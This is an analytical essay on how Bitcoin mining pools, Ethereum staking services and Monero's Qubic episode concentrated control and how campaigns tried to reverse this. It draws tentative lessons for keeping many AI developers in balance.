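# What crypto's decentralization campaigns show about keeping many AI developers in balance

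## How blockchains concentrate, and what pluralism among AI developers means

A blockchain is a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in sync, with no bank or company in charge. Bitcoin, the first, started in 2009. Ethereum and the privacy-focused currency Monero came later. Much of their appeal is that nobody controls them, yet control of each has tended to shift towards a few large operators. Since 2014, people in these communities have tried to reverse this by asking large operators for promises, putting public pressure on them, campaigning for people to switch software, writing penalties into the rules, and changing who makes which decisions.

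People who want many organisations to keep building advanced AI face a similar problem, with far less experience. They may be able to learn from more than a decade of crypto campaigns, but hardly anyone has tested the comparison directly, so most of the links between the two fields are inferred.

Pluralism among AI developers means that several independent organisations build leading AI systems and none can dominate the rest. A field of ten laboratories is not plural if one of them can dictate terms to the other nine, or if all ten answer to the same owner.

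### Who gets to write the record

A blockchain has nobody in charge, so it needs a rule for deciding who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. Bitcoin's rule is proof of work. Computers called miners gather recent transactions into a draft block and race to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by guessing. The winner adds its block and collects new coins plus fees. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes, or 144 a day, however many machines take part. The total computing power spent on the race is called the hashrate, and a miner's chance of winning any given block equals its share of the hashrate.

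Most miners join a mining pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares out the rewards. The pool's manager measures each member's contribution by counting guesses that almost solve the puzzle. *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and Li, 2019) describes this as an accurate and easy way to measure effort. The manager usually also decides which transactions go into the block. For this reason, *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) assigns the "effective power" of every machine in the pool to the manager and none to the machines' owners.

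Ethereum worked in a similar way until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, in which influence comes from locked-up coins. Anyone who deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, can run a validator, an account that votes on blocks and occasionally proposes one. A single validator can hold up to 2,048 ether, according to Chainstack, a company that hosts blockchain nodes. According to the Ethereum website's explainer *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, the software picks one validator at random every 12 seconds to propose a block, and every active validator votes once in each stretch of 32 such slots. A block reaches finality when validators with two-thirds of all staked coins have voted for it. Attackers who reversed it would then lose at least a third of all staked coins, because the rules destroy some or all of the stake of any validator that casts contradictory votes, a penalty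 called slashing.

Running an Ethereum validator takes some attention and a deposit of at least 32 ether, which is more than most holders own. Staking services run validators with other people's coins, much as mining pools mine with other people's machines.

A dominant party can also appear in the software that Ethereum's nodes run. Each node, or computer on the network, runs two programs called clients: an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that follows the votes. Separate teams have written several versions of each to a common specification. Unrelated operators in different countries can still fail at the same moment if they run the same client.

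### What a large share permits

Bitcoin nodes follow the valid chain with the most work behind it, so half of the hashrate is the critical share. Suppose a miner with share q of the hashrate tries to replace recent history from z blocks behind. If q is below one half, the chance of ever catching up is (q/(1 − q)) to the power z. With six blocks to make up, that chance is about two in a million for a miner with 10% of the hashrate and about 9% for one with 40%. At one half or more, catching up is certain. A majority miner can therefore pay for something, wait for the goods, and then publish a longer chain that omits the payment. It can also keep any transaction it chooses out of the record permanently.

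In June 2014, when a pool called GHash seemed to have passed half of Bitcoin's mining power, people disputed how much further a majority miner's power goes. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) claimed that a majority miner could change Bitcoin's rules at will, even awarding itself a million new coins. Readers objected in the comments that every node checks every block and rejects an invalid one, however much computing power is behind it. The readers were right about how the software works. The post's author replied that a majority miner could punish other participants until they accepted new rules. This is a claim about bargaining, and it is harder to dismiss. The post made a related point about power that its holder never uses: "It's difficult to negotiate with a guy who is holding a doomsday device." By inference, the same worry applies to a dominant AI developer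 that has so far behaved well.

Miners can also cause trouble with well under half of the hashrate. Kwon and colleagues put the threshold for "selfish mining" at about a third. In selfish mining, a miner hides newly found blocks so that rivals waste effort on an outdated chain.

In Ethereum the critical shares follow from the two-thirds vote. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, another page on the Ethereum website, goes through them in order:

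- **More than one third of stake** can block finality, simply by not voting. New blocks still appear but none becomes irreversible. The rules respond with an inactivity leak, a growing charge on the absent validators that shrinks their stake until the rest again make up two-thirds.
- **At 34%**, an attacker who can also control when messages arrive could finalize two conflicting chains, by voting on both and steering half of the honest validators to each (34 + 33 = 67). The attacker would lose the entire stake.
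- **More than half** can decide which recent blocks stand and which transactions to shut out.
- **Two-thirds** can finalize whatever it likes, and can rewrite blocks that were already final.

Even someone who holds two-thirds of the stake cannot create ether from nothing or empty a stranger's account, because execution clients check each transaction against the rules. That protection depends on the clients being correct. If more than two-thirds of validators run the same client and a bug makes it accept an invalid block, they will finalize a false chain without any attacker. Those validators cannot simply switch to the correct chain, because they would face slashing or a slow and costly exit, according to the Ethereum website's *Client diversity*. A client with more than a third of validators can stop finality just by failing, so the page recommends that every client stay below a third. On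 Holesky, a test network, client bugs led a supermajority of validators to vote for an invalid chain, according to *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

### Why concentration comes back

None of this requires a conspiracy. A miner with 0.01% of Bitcoin's hashrate has regular electricity bills but irregular income. The network produces 144 blocks a day, so the miner finds one about every 69 days on average. Because blocks arrive at random, the miner has a 37% chance (1/e) of finding none in 69 days and about a 14% chance of finding none in twice that time.

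Cong and colleagues estimated what joining a pool was worth to the owner of one ordinary mining machine in early 2018. Mining alone, the machine would have found a block about once in thirty years by their figures. Its expected income was about $9.26 a day whether or not it joined a pool. But an owner with $100,000 of wealth and a moderate dislike of risk would have valued mining alone at only $4.00 a day, and membership of a large pool at almost the full $9.26. Miners therefore joined pools, whose share of hashrate rose from 5% in June 2011 to nearly 100% by late 2015.

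According to Cong and colleagues, the largest pool need not end up with every miner, even though it pays most steadily. A miner can divide machines among several small pools and get the same steady income that one giant pool would give. If all miners did so freely, pool sizes would not matter. The advantage of size also fades quickly as pools grow. In a 30-day month, a pool with 1% of hashrate finds about 43 blocks, and luck typically moves that count by 15% either way. For a pool with 25%, luck moves the count by only 3%, but few miners will care much about the difference.

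In practice, some miners stay with a pool out of habit or loyalty, which gives the pool some freedom to set its fee. The model then predicts that bigger pools charge more. Each new machine makes the puzzle harder for machines already running, and a big pool has more of those, so it loses more by attracting new machines. Its higher fee slows its growth. As predicted, larger Bitcoin pools charged higher fees and grew more slowly in percentage terms from 2011 to 2018. The leading pool kept changing, but mining remained an oligopoly, with the five largest pools holding between 62% and 75% of hashrate in every year from 2013 to 2018.

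Pools only coordinate machines, and somebody has to own them. Here size brings real savings, in cheap power, cooling and bulk purchases. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, modelled miners who compete for a prize of fixed value 1, each buying as much computing power as pays. If the total computing power is Q, a miner who already has a share x of it gains (1 − x)/Q from one more unit. The miner keeps buying until that gain equals the unit's cost, c, which gives

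x = 1 − cQ.

Miners with equal costs end up the same size, but small differences in cost make their sizes surprisingly unequal. A miner whose costs are 20% below those of any active rival must hold at least 20% of all the computing power, not just 20% more than the rival. A miner who faces three competitors with costs 20% lower and five with costs 10% lower will not mine, because those advantages add up to 110%, and a total of 100% or more shuts a miner out.

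Economies of scale make concentration worse. Arnosti and Weinberg consider a case in which rewards rise very slightly faster than investment, so that a second machine effectively costs 98.6% as much as the first. That alone limits the market to 100 miners, even if all of them have identical costs. They conclude that concentration is a natural result of Bitcoin's incentives. This does not contradict Cong and colleagues, who asked whether pools must merge and assumed no economies of scale in mining itself. Arnosti and Weinberg's model seems the closer match for AI developers, whose costs are largely chips, power and data centres. But this is an inference, and the fit is loose because the model assumes a prize of fixed size, unlike the market for AI.

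*Proof-of-stake (PoS)* claims that economies of scale do not apply to staking as they do to mining. That is fair for a single validator, which can run on a normal laptop, but staking services benefit from size in a different way. Because staked coins are locked, some services give each customer a token that represents the deposit, which the customer can sell or borrow against at any time. The token with the most holders is the easiest to sell without moving its price, and lenders have the most reason to accept it as collateral. A new customer therefore has good reason to choose the largest service, even if a smaller one is just as safe and cheap.

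Client software stays concentrated mostly through inertia. Feist (2022), in *Run the majority client at your own peril*, pointed out that stakers bear the burden of switching to a less common client while the whole network benefits. Ethereum can't pay them to switch, because validators could fake any evidence of which client they run. Any performance gap between clients therefore matters a good deal. Ahmad Bitar, a developer at Nethermind, which makes a rival to the leading execution client Geth, told DL News that for big stakers a difference of even 1% "could amount to a lot of money".

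To learn whether better rules could fix these problems in general, Kwon and colleagues asked when a blockchain would end up with many participants of nearly equal power. They found four conditions that are together sufficient: enough nodes earn rewards, participants earn no more by handing their resources to somebody else than by running their own node, they earn no more by running several nodes than by running one, and the gap between the richest participants and the rest closes over time.

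The last two conditions conflict. To close the gap, the rules have to favour small nodes over large ones, but a rich participant can then pose as many small ones. The only remedy is a Sybil cost, Kwon and colleagues' term for an extra charge that one person pays for running several nodes but separate people running one node each do not. If a blockchain lets anyone join under any name, there is no known way to impose this charge without a trusted outsider to check identities. Without a Sybil cost, the chance of reaching near-equality depends on how unequal the participants were to begin with. In Bitcoin, the miner at the 15th percentile had less than 0.0015% of the power of the richest, which makes the chance practically zero.

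The result is about near-equality, a far more ambitious goal than keeping any one party below a third or a half, so it does not mean the campaigns must fail. It does explain why so many of them have had to rely on persuasion. Again by inference, the task may be easier in AI, because the companies that train leading models are few, large and known by name, and governments already act as the trusted outsider that blockchains lack.

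### Putting a number on it

Studies in this field often use two measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice considers a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated and anything above that highly concentrated (*Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024). The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties whose combined share passes a critical threshold. Srinivasan and Lee introduced it in *Quantifying Decentralization* with a threshold of 51% and allowed for others where they fit better.

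In a hypothetical market, five pools have 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of hashrate. The HHI is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 144 + 64 = 2,658. The two largest pools together have 65%, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 at a threshold of one half. At a threshold of one third it is 1, because the largest pool exceeds that alone. The table shows the effects of two changes.

| Invented market | Shares (%) | HHI | Nakamoto, one half | Nakamoto, one third |
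|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40, 25, 15, 12, 8 | 2,658 | 2 | 1 |
| Leader loses five points to the smallest pool | 35, 25, 15, 13, 12 | 2,388 | 2 | 1 |
| Leader splits into two names, same owner | 25, 20, 20, 15, 12, 8 | 1,858 | 3 | 2 |

A real shift of five points lowers the HHI but leaves the Nakamoto coefficient unchanged, because the coefficient changes only in whole numbers. The split improves both numbers much more without changing who is in control. The accuracy of either measure depends on knowing who actually controls each named entity.

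D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker run by a seller of mining equipment, gave real Bitcoin mining an HHI of 1,491 for the month to mid-June 2026. The largest pool had 27.1% of blocks, and three pools together had more than half. That HHI counts as moderate concentration under the American authorities' current cut-offs, though D-Central calls it "unconcentrated" using older, looser ones. The tracker identifies pools by the tags they put in their own blocks, so it would miss a split like the one in the table.

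The choice of what to count can matter more than the formula. Srinivasan and Lee looked at six parts of each system, including miners, developers and client software, and took the lowest Nakamoto coefficient as the score for the whole. In July 2017 both Bitcoin and Ethereum scored 1, because a single client ran on most nodes of each, though mining looked much less concentrated. An AI industry could likewise have many developers who all depend on one chip supplier. The HHI is easy to apply to such a market. The Nakamoto coefficient is harder to apply because it needs a critical share, and AI development has no vote that passes at two-thirds, so any threshold is a judgement call.

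### Three tests for a campaign

It is hard to tell whether a pool's share has changed, because observers infer its hashrate from the blocks it happens to find. A pool with a steady 30% will often appear to have anywhere from 22% to 38% on a single day. Over a month, the range narrows to about 29 to 31%, so monthly figures can reveal changes too small to detect in daily ones. Even when a pool's share does fall, the campaign has achieved little if that share went to the second-largest pool or to a new name with the same owner.

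A year or more is a better period for judging whether a fall in share has lasted, because the pressures towards concentration are permanent and outlast public attention. If a share falls for a few weeks while everyone is watching and then creeps back, that is weak evidence of anything except the effect of being watched.

The easiest test to get wrong is whether the campaign caused the drop. People start campaigns when a share is alarmingly high, and Cong and colleagues found that large pools tend to lose share anyway, because they charge higher fees and grow more slowly. Some of the drops that followed campaigns would therefore have happened without them. Other events may also contribute, such as an outage at a pool, a government ban on mining, or a competitor's release of better software. The evidence that a campaign caused a drop is stronger when the drop came soon after it, when similar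 pools or services that nobody targeted did not also lose share, and when the people who moved gave the campaign as their reason.

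## Mining pools that came close to a majority

Bitcoin and Monero users have tried several times to persuade miners to leave a pool that was nearing half of the hashrate. Three episodes left enough dated evidence to judge what these efforts achieved: GHash.io on Bitcoin in 2014, MineXMR on Monero in 2022, and Qubic on Monero in 2025. GHash's owner wanted the community's trust. MineXMR's operators closed their pool without giving a reason. Qubic's founder announced from the start that the aim was to dominate.

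### GHash's first promise

GHash.io belonged to CEX.IO, a London-registered company that ran a bitcoin exchange and sold contracts on its own mining machines to the public. The pool charged no fee, so its growth was not slowed by the higher fees that most large pools charge. Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, writes in *On Mining* (2014) that the pool could do without fees because of its link with CEX.IO, whose machines supplied a quarter of the pool's hashrate.

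SiliconANGLE's *GHash.IO mining pool getting too big* (2014) reported that in January 2014 GHash's share jumped from 32% to 42% in 24 hours. Posts urging miners to leave took over the Bitcoin forum on Reddit. CEX.IO quickly promised in a press release to take "all necessary precautions to prevent reaching 51%", to stop admitting new independent miners for a while, and to let its customers mine with other pools.

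GHash's share fell from 42% to 38% within a day, and CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack* treated this as a sign that the boycott was working. It may have been, but luck alone typically moves a 40% pool's share of the blocks found in a day by four points in either direction, so the drop is weak evidence that miners left the pool.

Both of the January reports give 51% as the ceiling CEX.IO promised. It promised to stay under 40% only in July, after the June breach. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014), also published in July, mistakenly claimed that the pool had broken a 40% promise in June.

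### The breach in June

On 13 June 2014, GHash had about 48% of the hashrate and the next pool, Discus Fish, had 11%, according to CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014). The same day, two Cornell researchers, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, announced that GHash had reached 51% over 12 hours. In Hacking Distributed's *In GHash Bitcoin Trusts* (2014), they argued that 72 blocks was too long a period for luck to explain the result.

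Seventy-two blocks is a small sample, and a pool with a true share of 45% would find at least 37 of them about one time in six. Three days later, Hacking Distributed's follow-up, *How a Mining Monopoly Can Attack Bitcoin* (2014), gave better evidence, a 55% share for GHash over about 24 hours. A 45% pool would reach that share only about one day in a hundred. GHash was therefore probably at or very near half, and CEX.IO had failed to keep its January promise.

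Citing the community's concern, BitFury, a large mining company, withdrew 1.5 petahashes per second from GHash, out of a network total of about 100, and said it would move more within 72 hours. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, wrote about selling half of his bitcoins. At least one miner sabotaged the pool by staying in it and collecting pay for near-misses while throwing away every winning block. Buterin estimated that a saboteur with one petahash per second could cut the profits of everyone in GHash by about 2.5%, enough to cancel the advantage of its zero fee. Somebody also flooded the pool's website with junk traffic and knocked it offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *GHash gains 51 percent of Bitcoin’s mining power, should you worry?* (2014).

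By 16 June GHash had 31% of the hashrate. Three days later Buterin put it at 35%, with Discus Fish up to 16%. Luck would not normally produce a fall from nearly half to about a third within a week. The fall came right after the alarm, the second-largest pool, which the campaign had not targeted, gained share, and the one big miner known to have left cited the campaign. This is about as good as the evidence for a campaign gets. It is slightly weakened because sabotage and attacks on the pool would also have lowered its block count, so some of the lost share may not have been miners leaving, and because about five of the points GHash lost seem to have gone to the second-largest pool.

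### What the 39.99% promise was worth

CEX.IO at first resisted any limit on its growth. In a statement that CoinDesk's *Ghash.io* reported on 16 June, the company opposed "temporary solutions", which it thought would only delay the problem by weeks or months, and said such limits went against fair competition. It called for a meeting of the leading pools instead.

The meeting took place in London on 9 July. CEX.IO's own summary, *51% Discussion* (2014), lists fifteen participants, including Todd and Sirer but nobody from Discus Fish. They agreed that no existing technical fix was ready to use. GHash then issued a "voluntary statement" that it was "not aiming to overcome 39.99%" of Bitcoin's hashrate. It said it would ask miners to switch their machines to other pools if it came close. Peernova, which was developing its own pool, promised a similar cap, according to CoinDesk's *GHash Commits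 to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit*.

GHash's promise relied entirely on asking miners to leave a pool that charged them nothing. SiliconANGLE pointed out that a rival pool, BTC Guild, had for over a year planned to raise its fees and close registration if it grew too large. A pool can take both of those steps without anyone's cooperation.

Developers also objected to the size of the cap. In *Mining Hashrate Caps*, a message to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, Friedenbach (2014) asked why anyone would accept a pool that promised to limit itself to "*only* a 50% chance" of reversing a payment with six confirmations. Many sellers wait for six confirmations, meaning the block that contains the payment and five more after it, before they hand over goods.

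The 50% may seem to conflict with the 9% given earlier as a 40% miner's chance of catching up from six blocks behind. The difference is that a thief doesn't wait for the six confirmations before starting work. The attacker begins a secret chain as soon as the payment goes out. While the honest miners find six blocks, an attacker with 40% of the hashrate finds four on average (6 × 0.4/0.6), and so is typically only two blocks behind when the goods arrive. The chance of catching up from there is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, gave a formula that averages over all the attacker's possible luck. For an attacker with share q and a seller who waits for z confirmations, it is

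"Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System" gives a formula for the probability P that an attacker, such as a mining pool, can still reverse a transaction after z blocks have been added on top of the one containing it. If the attacker controls a share q of the network's mining power, and q is less than one half, then P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) × (1 − (q/(1 − q))^(z − k)), summed over k from 0 to z, where λ = zq/(1 − q).

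Here k is the number of blocks the attacker has found by the time the seller is satisfied. With q = 0.4 and z = 6, the result is 0.504. The table gives the results for other shares.

| Attacker's share of hashrate | Chance of reversing six confirmations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

The risk rises steadily, and nothing special happens at 40%. Waiting longer helps less than one might hope: by Friedenbach's figures, a 40% attacker still succeeds 18% of the time after 19 confirmations, which take more than three hours. A ceiling of 20% would have offered real protection. (Ethereum users later debated a staking pledge of 22%, though the critical shares there are different.)

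All of this assumes that a pool's miners keep working for it during an attack. About three-quarters of GHash's hashrate belonged to outsiders who could leave. Princeton CITP described such a pool as a coalition whose leader has power only while the members stay, but added that the leader could pay them to stay with some of the takings. Miners might also find out about an attack too late. Buterin noted that most mining machines were too weak to check the blockchain and relied on the pool to tell them which block to build on.

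### Why GHash disappeared

The 39.99% promise soon stopped mattering, because by January 2015 GHash was down to about 12% of the network, according to NewsBTC's *Weak Bitcoin Values Force CEX.IO Suspend Cloud Mining Services*. Pick (2015) reported in *CEX.io Suspending Cloud Mining Service as Weak Bitcoin Prices Take Their Toll* that CEX.IO had just suspended its customers' mining contracts because a lower bitcoin price and a harder puzzle had made them unprofitable. Late that year CEX.IO had still not resumed its own mining, according to CryptoCoinsNews' *GHash CEX Scaling Back Mining Pool*.

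GHash's final closure was announced in October 2016. The blogger organofcorti (2016), who compiled weekly pool statistics, gave three causes in *October 23rd 2016 Mining Pool Statistics*. Some miners had left after the pool passed 40%. CEX.IO's own mining had become unprofitable, and the smaller pool then paid less steadily, which put off cautious miners. The biggest cause was a security hole that other pools had already patched. Somebody exploited it for months at the miners' expense, GHash was slow to fix it even after being warned, and as far as organofcorti knew, it never compensated anyone.

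GHash's share fell and stayed down, but the alarm explains mainly the first drop. Bad business conditions and bad service account for much of the rest. DeepBit and BTC Guild, the only other pools that had held more than 40% for any length of time, also closed, for different reasons. DeepBit lost its miners, while BTC Guild's operator was worried about the legality of running a pool.

### MineXMR: thousands of miners who stayed

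Monero's developers chose a puzzle that suits ordinary computer processors so that anyone with a PC can mine, but miners still joined large pools. In February 2022, MineXMR had 44% of the hashrate, almost twice as much as the next two pools combined, according to The Block's *Concerns grow over Monero mining pool*. Worried users called on miners to switch pools, much as Bitcoin users had in 2014.

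Few miners left MineXMR. When the pool announced that it would close on 12 August, it still had about 40% of the hashrate and nearly 9,500 miners, according to its own statistics as reported in ForkLog's *Monero’s largest mining pool MineXMR to shut down*. Its share had fallen by a net of around four points during half a year of concern, though it may have swung further in between.

One likely reason is that MineXMR had no known equivalent of BitFury, a single customer large enough that its departure would make news and shift the total. MineXMR's average miner supplied about 0.004% of Monero's hashrate, so one who left would have the trouble of choosing another pool and make no visible difference to the network. MineXMR had also not reached half of the hashrate, so the danger never became undeniable. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody seems to have surveyed the miners.

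The closure removed the dominant pool completely, but there is no evidence that the boycott caused it. The operators gave no official reason, and they closed the pool months after the alarm with most of its share intact. They may have tired of the criticism, or they may have had an unrelated legal, financial or personal reason. We can conclude only that one decision by an operator removed the pool after appeals to thousands of miners had failed to.

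### Qubic: an operator that wanted a majority

Public pressure depends on the operator not wanting to be seen as a threat. In 2025 Monero faced an operator that advertised itself as one. This was Qubic, a separate blockchain that directs its miners' computing power to outside tasks. CryptoSlate's *Monero community pushes back as Qubic’s 51% hash rate bid falters* reported that Qubic's founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, used X to promote an "economic" campaign to dominate Monero's hashrate. Qubic sold the Monero it mined, used part of the proceeds to buy back and destroy its own token, and paid miners bonuses. Princeton CITP had imagined a pool using similar payments to hold its coalition together, whereas Qubic used them to build one.

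On 12 August Qubic claimed to have passed 51% of Monero's mining power, and the network replaced six recent blocks, according to Bitcoinist's *Monero Eyes ‘Detective Mining’ Defense After Qubic Attack*. Yellow's *Monero Proposes 'Detective Mining' Solution Following 51% Threat* noted that exchanges including Kraken paused Monero deposits.

The claim of a majority was hard to check because Monero's blocks don't show who mined them. For *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) collected blocks from their own Monero node and from public ones. These included orphans, which are valid blocks that lost the race to join the chain. During the last three weeks of the study, they also queried Qubic's pool every five seconds to see which block its miners were working on. They obtained further records from Monero users who had been watching Qubic's network. They first identified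 Qubic's blocks by patterns in a spare data field. Of the 13,000 blocks they labelled this way, 12,989 also appeared in the users' records. They could also check their labels against keys that Qubic published each week, which revealed the rewards it had received.

Qubic mined 13,782 of the 58,944 Monero blocks observed between August and mid-October, or 23.38%. Its share approached or passed 50% in a few hours, but never reached 51% over a day or a week. The hourly peaks are weak evidence of a majority because Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour. A pool with a steady 35% share would find more than half of them about once every 33 hours by chance.

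Lee and Kim also identified ten periods in which Qubic appeared to be hiding new blocks, a tactic known as selfish mining. Its average share in those periods was 28.33%, but its accepted blocks came to only 25.11% of the number the network should have produced. The strategy failed largely because Qubic lost most ties. When it released a hidden block to compete with an honest miner's block, the other miners had usually seen the honest one first and built on it. A selfish miner who loses every tie needs more than a third of the hashrate to profit.

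Selfish mining also had a delayed benefit for Qubic. It slowed the chain, so the software made the puzzle easier, and Qubic then found blocks with less computation. Lee and Kim estimated that this gained Qubic about 462 extra blocks. Even so, over the ten periods and the gaps after them, Qubic ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

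The campaign may have been meant to win publicity rather than mining income. Zawy (2025), in *Qubic attack on Monero*, called it a costly advertising gimmick. If so, it did not clearly succeed. Between 1 August and 17 October, Qubic's token lost 43% of its value, while Monero's price fell by 1%. Lee and Kim caution that prices alone can't show whether the publicity was worth it. Qubic's team had meanwhile named Dogecoin as its next target, according to ForkLog's *Qubic versus Monero* (2025).

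Monero users responded with countermeasures as well as criticism. Some connected to Qubic's internal network, rebuilt its hidden blocks from the messages there, and sent them to Monero nodes before Qubic was ready to release them. Qubic then encrypted the messages, but observers broke the first, simple cipher, so Qubic changed its methods several times. It later began leaving transactions out of the drafts it shared, which made it impossible to rebuild the blocks in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early releases had harmed Qubic.

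Monero's developers and users also considered changes to the system:

- **Detective mining**, proposed by Riccardo Spagni, a former lead maintainer of Monero, would have honest pools read the attacker's instructions to its miners and build on the hidden block themselves. It needs no change to Monero's rules, but Qubic's missing transactions make it risky, and honest miners would be extending an attacker's chain.
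- **Checkpoints** would have nodes fetch a list of settled blocks from a trusted source and refuse to rewrite anything before them. A forum post seeking opinions, *Monero community input needed*, conceded that this would make Monero temporarily less decentralized.
- **Merge mining**, one of the options listed by Morton, in *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat*, would let miners work on Monero and a larger currency such as Bitcoin at once. Zawy objected that Bitcoin's miners could then attack Monero.

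Zawy blamed Monero's choice of hardware. Bitcoin's specialised chips are worth little if Bitcoin fails, so their owners have a reason to protect it. Someone who mines Monero on an ordinary processor can rent out the processor or mine another coin the next day. If Zawy is right, the design that opened mining to everyone also made miners easy to hire away. That is plausible, but GHash came closer to a lasting majority than Qubic did, and its miners used specialised chips.

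### Bitcoin's pools since GHash

Public alarm worked best against GHash, where the emergency was visible, one large miner could act at once, and the owner cared what people thought. It persuaded few of MineXMR's miners to leave. Qubic was not open to persuasion, and its share seems to have been limited by what it could afford and how many miners it could attract. This suggests that an AI developer that openly aims to dominate would also be limited by its money and the support it could attract, rather than by public alarm.

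Even the success of 2014 did little to restrain later pools. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the Bitcoin developer b10c (2025) counted blocks by the name each pool puts in them and averaged the results over 31 days. The table adds shares for 2026 from Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*.

| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | under 30% | under 65% |
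| 2019 to 2022 | about 35% | about 75% |
| December 2023 | over 55% | 90% |
| 2026 | 48% | 86% |

Much of the rise came from Foundry, an American pool that mined its first blocks at the end of 2020, had about 17% of the hashrate a year later, and reached 30% in January 2023. AntPool, which belongs to the chip maker Bitmain, grew from about 10% in 2020 to more than 25% in 2024 before it fell back. In 2026 Hashrate Index put Foundry at 30.1%, AntPool at 18.3%, ViaBTC at 13.0% and F2Pool at 10.0%. In October, Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* that the exchange Binance would close its pool in November, which was likely to send its miners to larger operators. Binance's pool had only about 2% of the hashrate, so the direct effect should be small.

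Foundry has stayed near 30% since 2023 without a public panic. Its managers may remember GHash and prefer to stay well below half. The plateau could also be because pools usually grow more slowly once they are large, and we can't tell from the share figures which explanation is right.

People raised alarms in 2014 and 2022 when a single pool approached 50%. No single pool did so in December 2023, but two together had more than 55% and could have jointly done anything that GHash could have done alone. Buterin had made the same point in 2014, arguing that even after the panic, Bitcoin's safety depended on GHash not colluding with Discus Fish, a pool run by a nineteen-year-old in Hangzhou. Counting pools by name may even understate the problem, because some small pools appear to pass on AntPool's work under their own names.

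## Staking services asked to cap their own share

GHash.io promised to cap its share of Bitcoin's hashrate only after that share had come close to half. On Ethereum, campaigners tried to get such promises in advance. In May 2022, four months before Ethereum switched from mining to staking, a community organiser known as Superphiz asked which staking service would be the first to commit publicly to running no more than 22% of validators. Several small services made that commitment. Lido, the largest service, refused after holding a vote, but four years later its share was below 22%.

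### Why 22%

Finalizing a block requires votes from two-thirds of all staked coins. Three services with 22% each have only 66%, so they would need a fourth service to finalize a chain of their choosing. A third of two-thirds is 22.2%, so 22% is the highest whole-number cap that keeps three services below the threshold. Diva (2023), a staking service that proposed the same cap for itself, listed two more of Superphiz's reasons. The first is that if one service with 22% went offline, the remaining 78% could still finalize blocks. The second is that other companies would feel safer building on a network that was hard to capture.

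A 22% cap gives less protection against other problems. Any two services at 22% could together block finality by not voting, and any three would have a majority, enough to shut out transactions. The table compares 22% with other figures from the debate.

| Ceiling | Services needed to block finality | Services needed for a majority | Services needed to finalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
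| 22% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 33% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### What the services promised

By September 2023, at least five services had promised to limit themselves to 22% of all validators, or were preparing to, according to FXStreet's *Ethereum staking services agree to 22% limit of all validators*, which relied mostly on Superphiz's account. They were Rocket Pool, StakeWise, Stader Labs, Diva and Puffer Finance. All five were far below the limit, since each must have had less than the 8.7% held by Coinbase, the second-largest staker. Diva had not yet launched.

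Rocket Pool was the second-largest service of Lido's type, after Lido. It held deposits of 182,192 ether in June 2022, about 1.5% of all stake, according to Shen's *Lido, the largest Ether staking service, has a centralization problem* (2022). Its share was still under 2% in February 2023, when members voted on "a guiding set of principles", as CoinDesk's *Rocket Pool Community Voting Whether to Self-Limit Its Growth* (2023) described it.

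Those principles were looser than the headlines suggested. *RPIP-17* (Valdorff, 2022), which drafted them, capped Rocket Pool at 22% only if solo stakers and services Rocket Pool considered healthy held at least two-thirds of all stake. If services it considered unhealthy held half or more, the cap was 33%. Valdorff listed the unhealthy services as Lido at 29%, Coinbase at 13%, Kraken at 7.5% and Binance at 6.4%. Together they held about 56%, so by Valdorff's figures the looser cap applied from the start. The reasoning was that a bigger Rocket Pool would benefit Ethereum in such a market.

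Valdorff also suggested charges that would apply before the hard stop. In the stricter case, a fee on new deposits would start at 3% when Rocket Pool reached 16% of stake and rise by two points for each additional point of share, reaching 15% at a 22% share. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) put the staking yield at about 2.6% a year in autumn 2026, so a 15% fee would take nearly six years of a new customer's rewards. Such a fee would probably halt growth without a hard stop. But Valdorff wrote that Rocket Pool "should" take each step, not that it "must", reasoning that nobody could foresee the circumstances.

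Diva's proposal included an alternative in which Diva would stop creating validators at a 22% share but keep issuing tokens to new customers. The same rewards would then be spread over more tokens, and the falling yield would encourage people to stake elsewhere. The proposal, too, was only a statement of intent, and the company behind Diva kept the right to decide what to implement. According to Diva, StakeWise had made its promise on Twitter.

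In early 2024, Eridian noted in *Why doesn't Lido self-limit?* that no service had put its promise into code. None has had to keep its promise either, because only Lido ever grew large enough for a 22% cap to matter. One sceptic quoted by FXStreet doubted that the small services would have pushed for a cap in Lido's position: "Everyone is doing the economically selfish and rational thing here." That seems fair, since a service with 2% of the market gives up nothing by promising to stop at 22%, and the promise makes it look better than the leader. By the same reasoning, a small AI developer could just as easily promise never to dominate, and we would learn little from that promise about what the developer would do as the leader.

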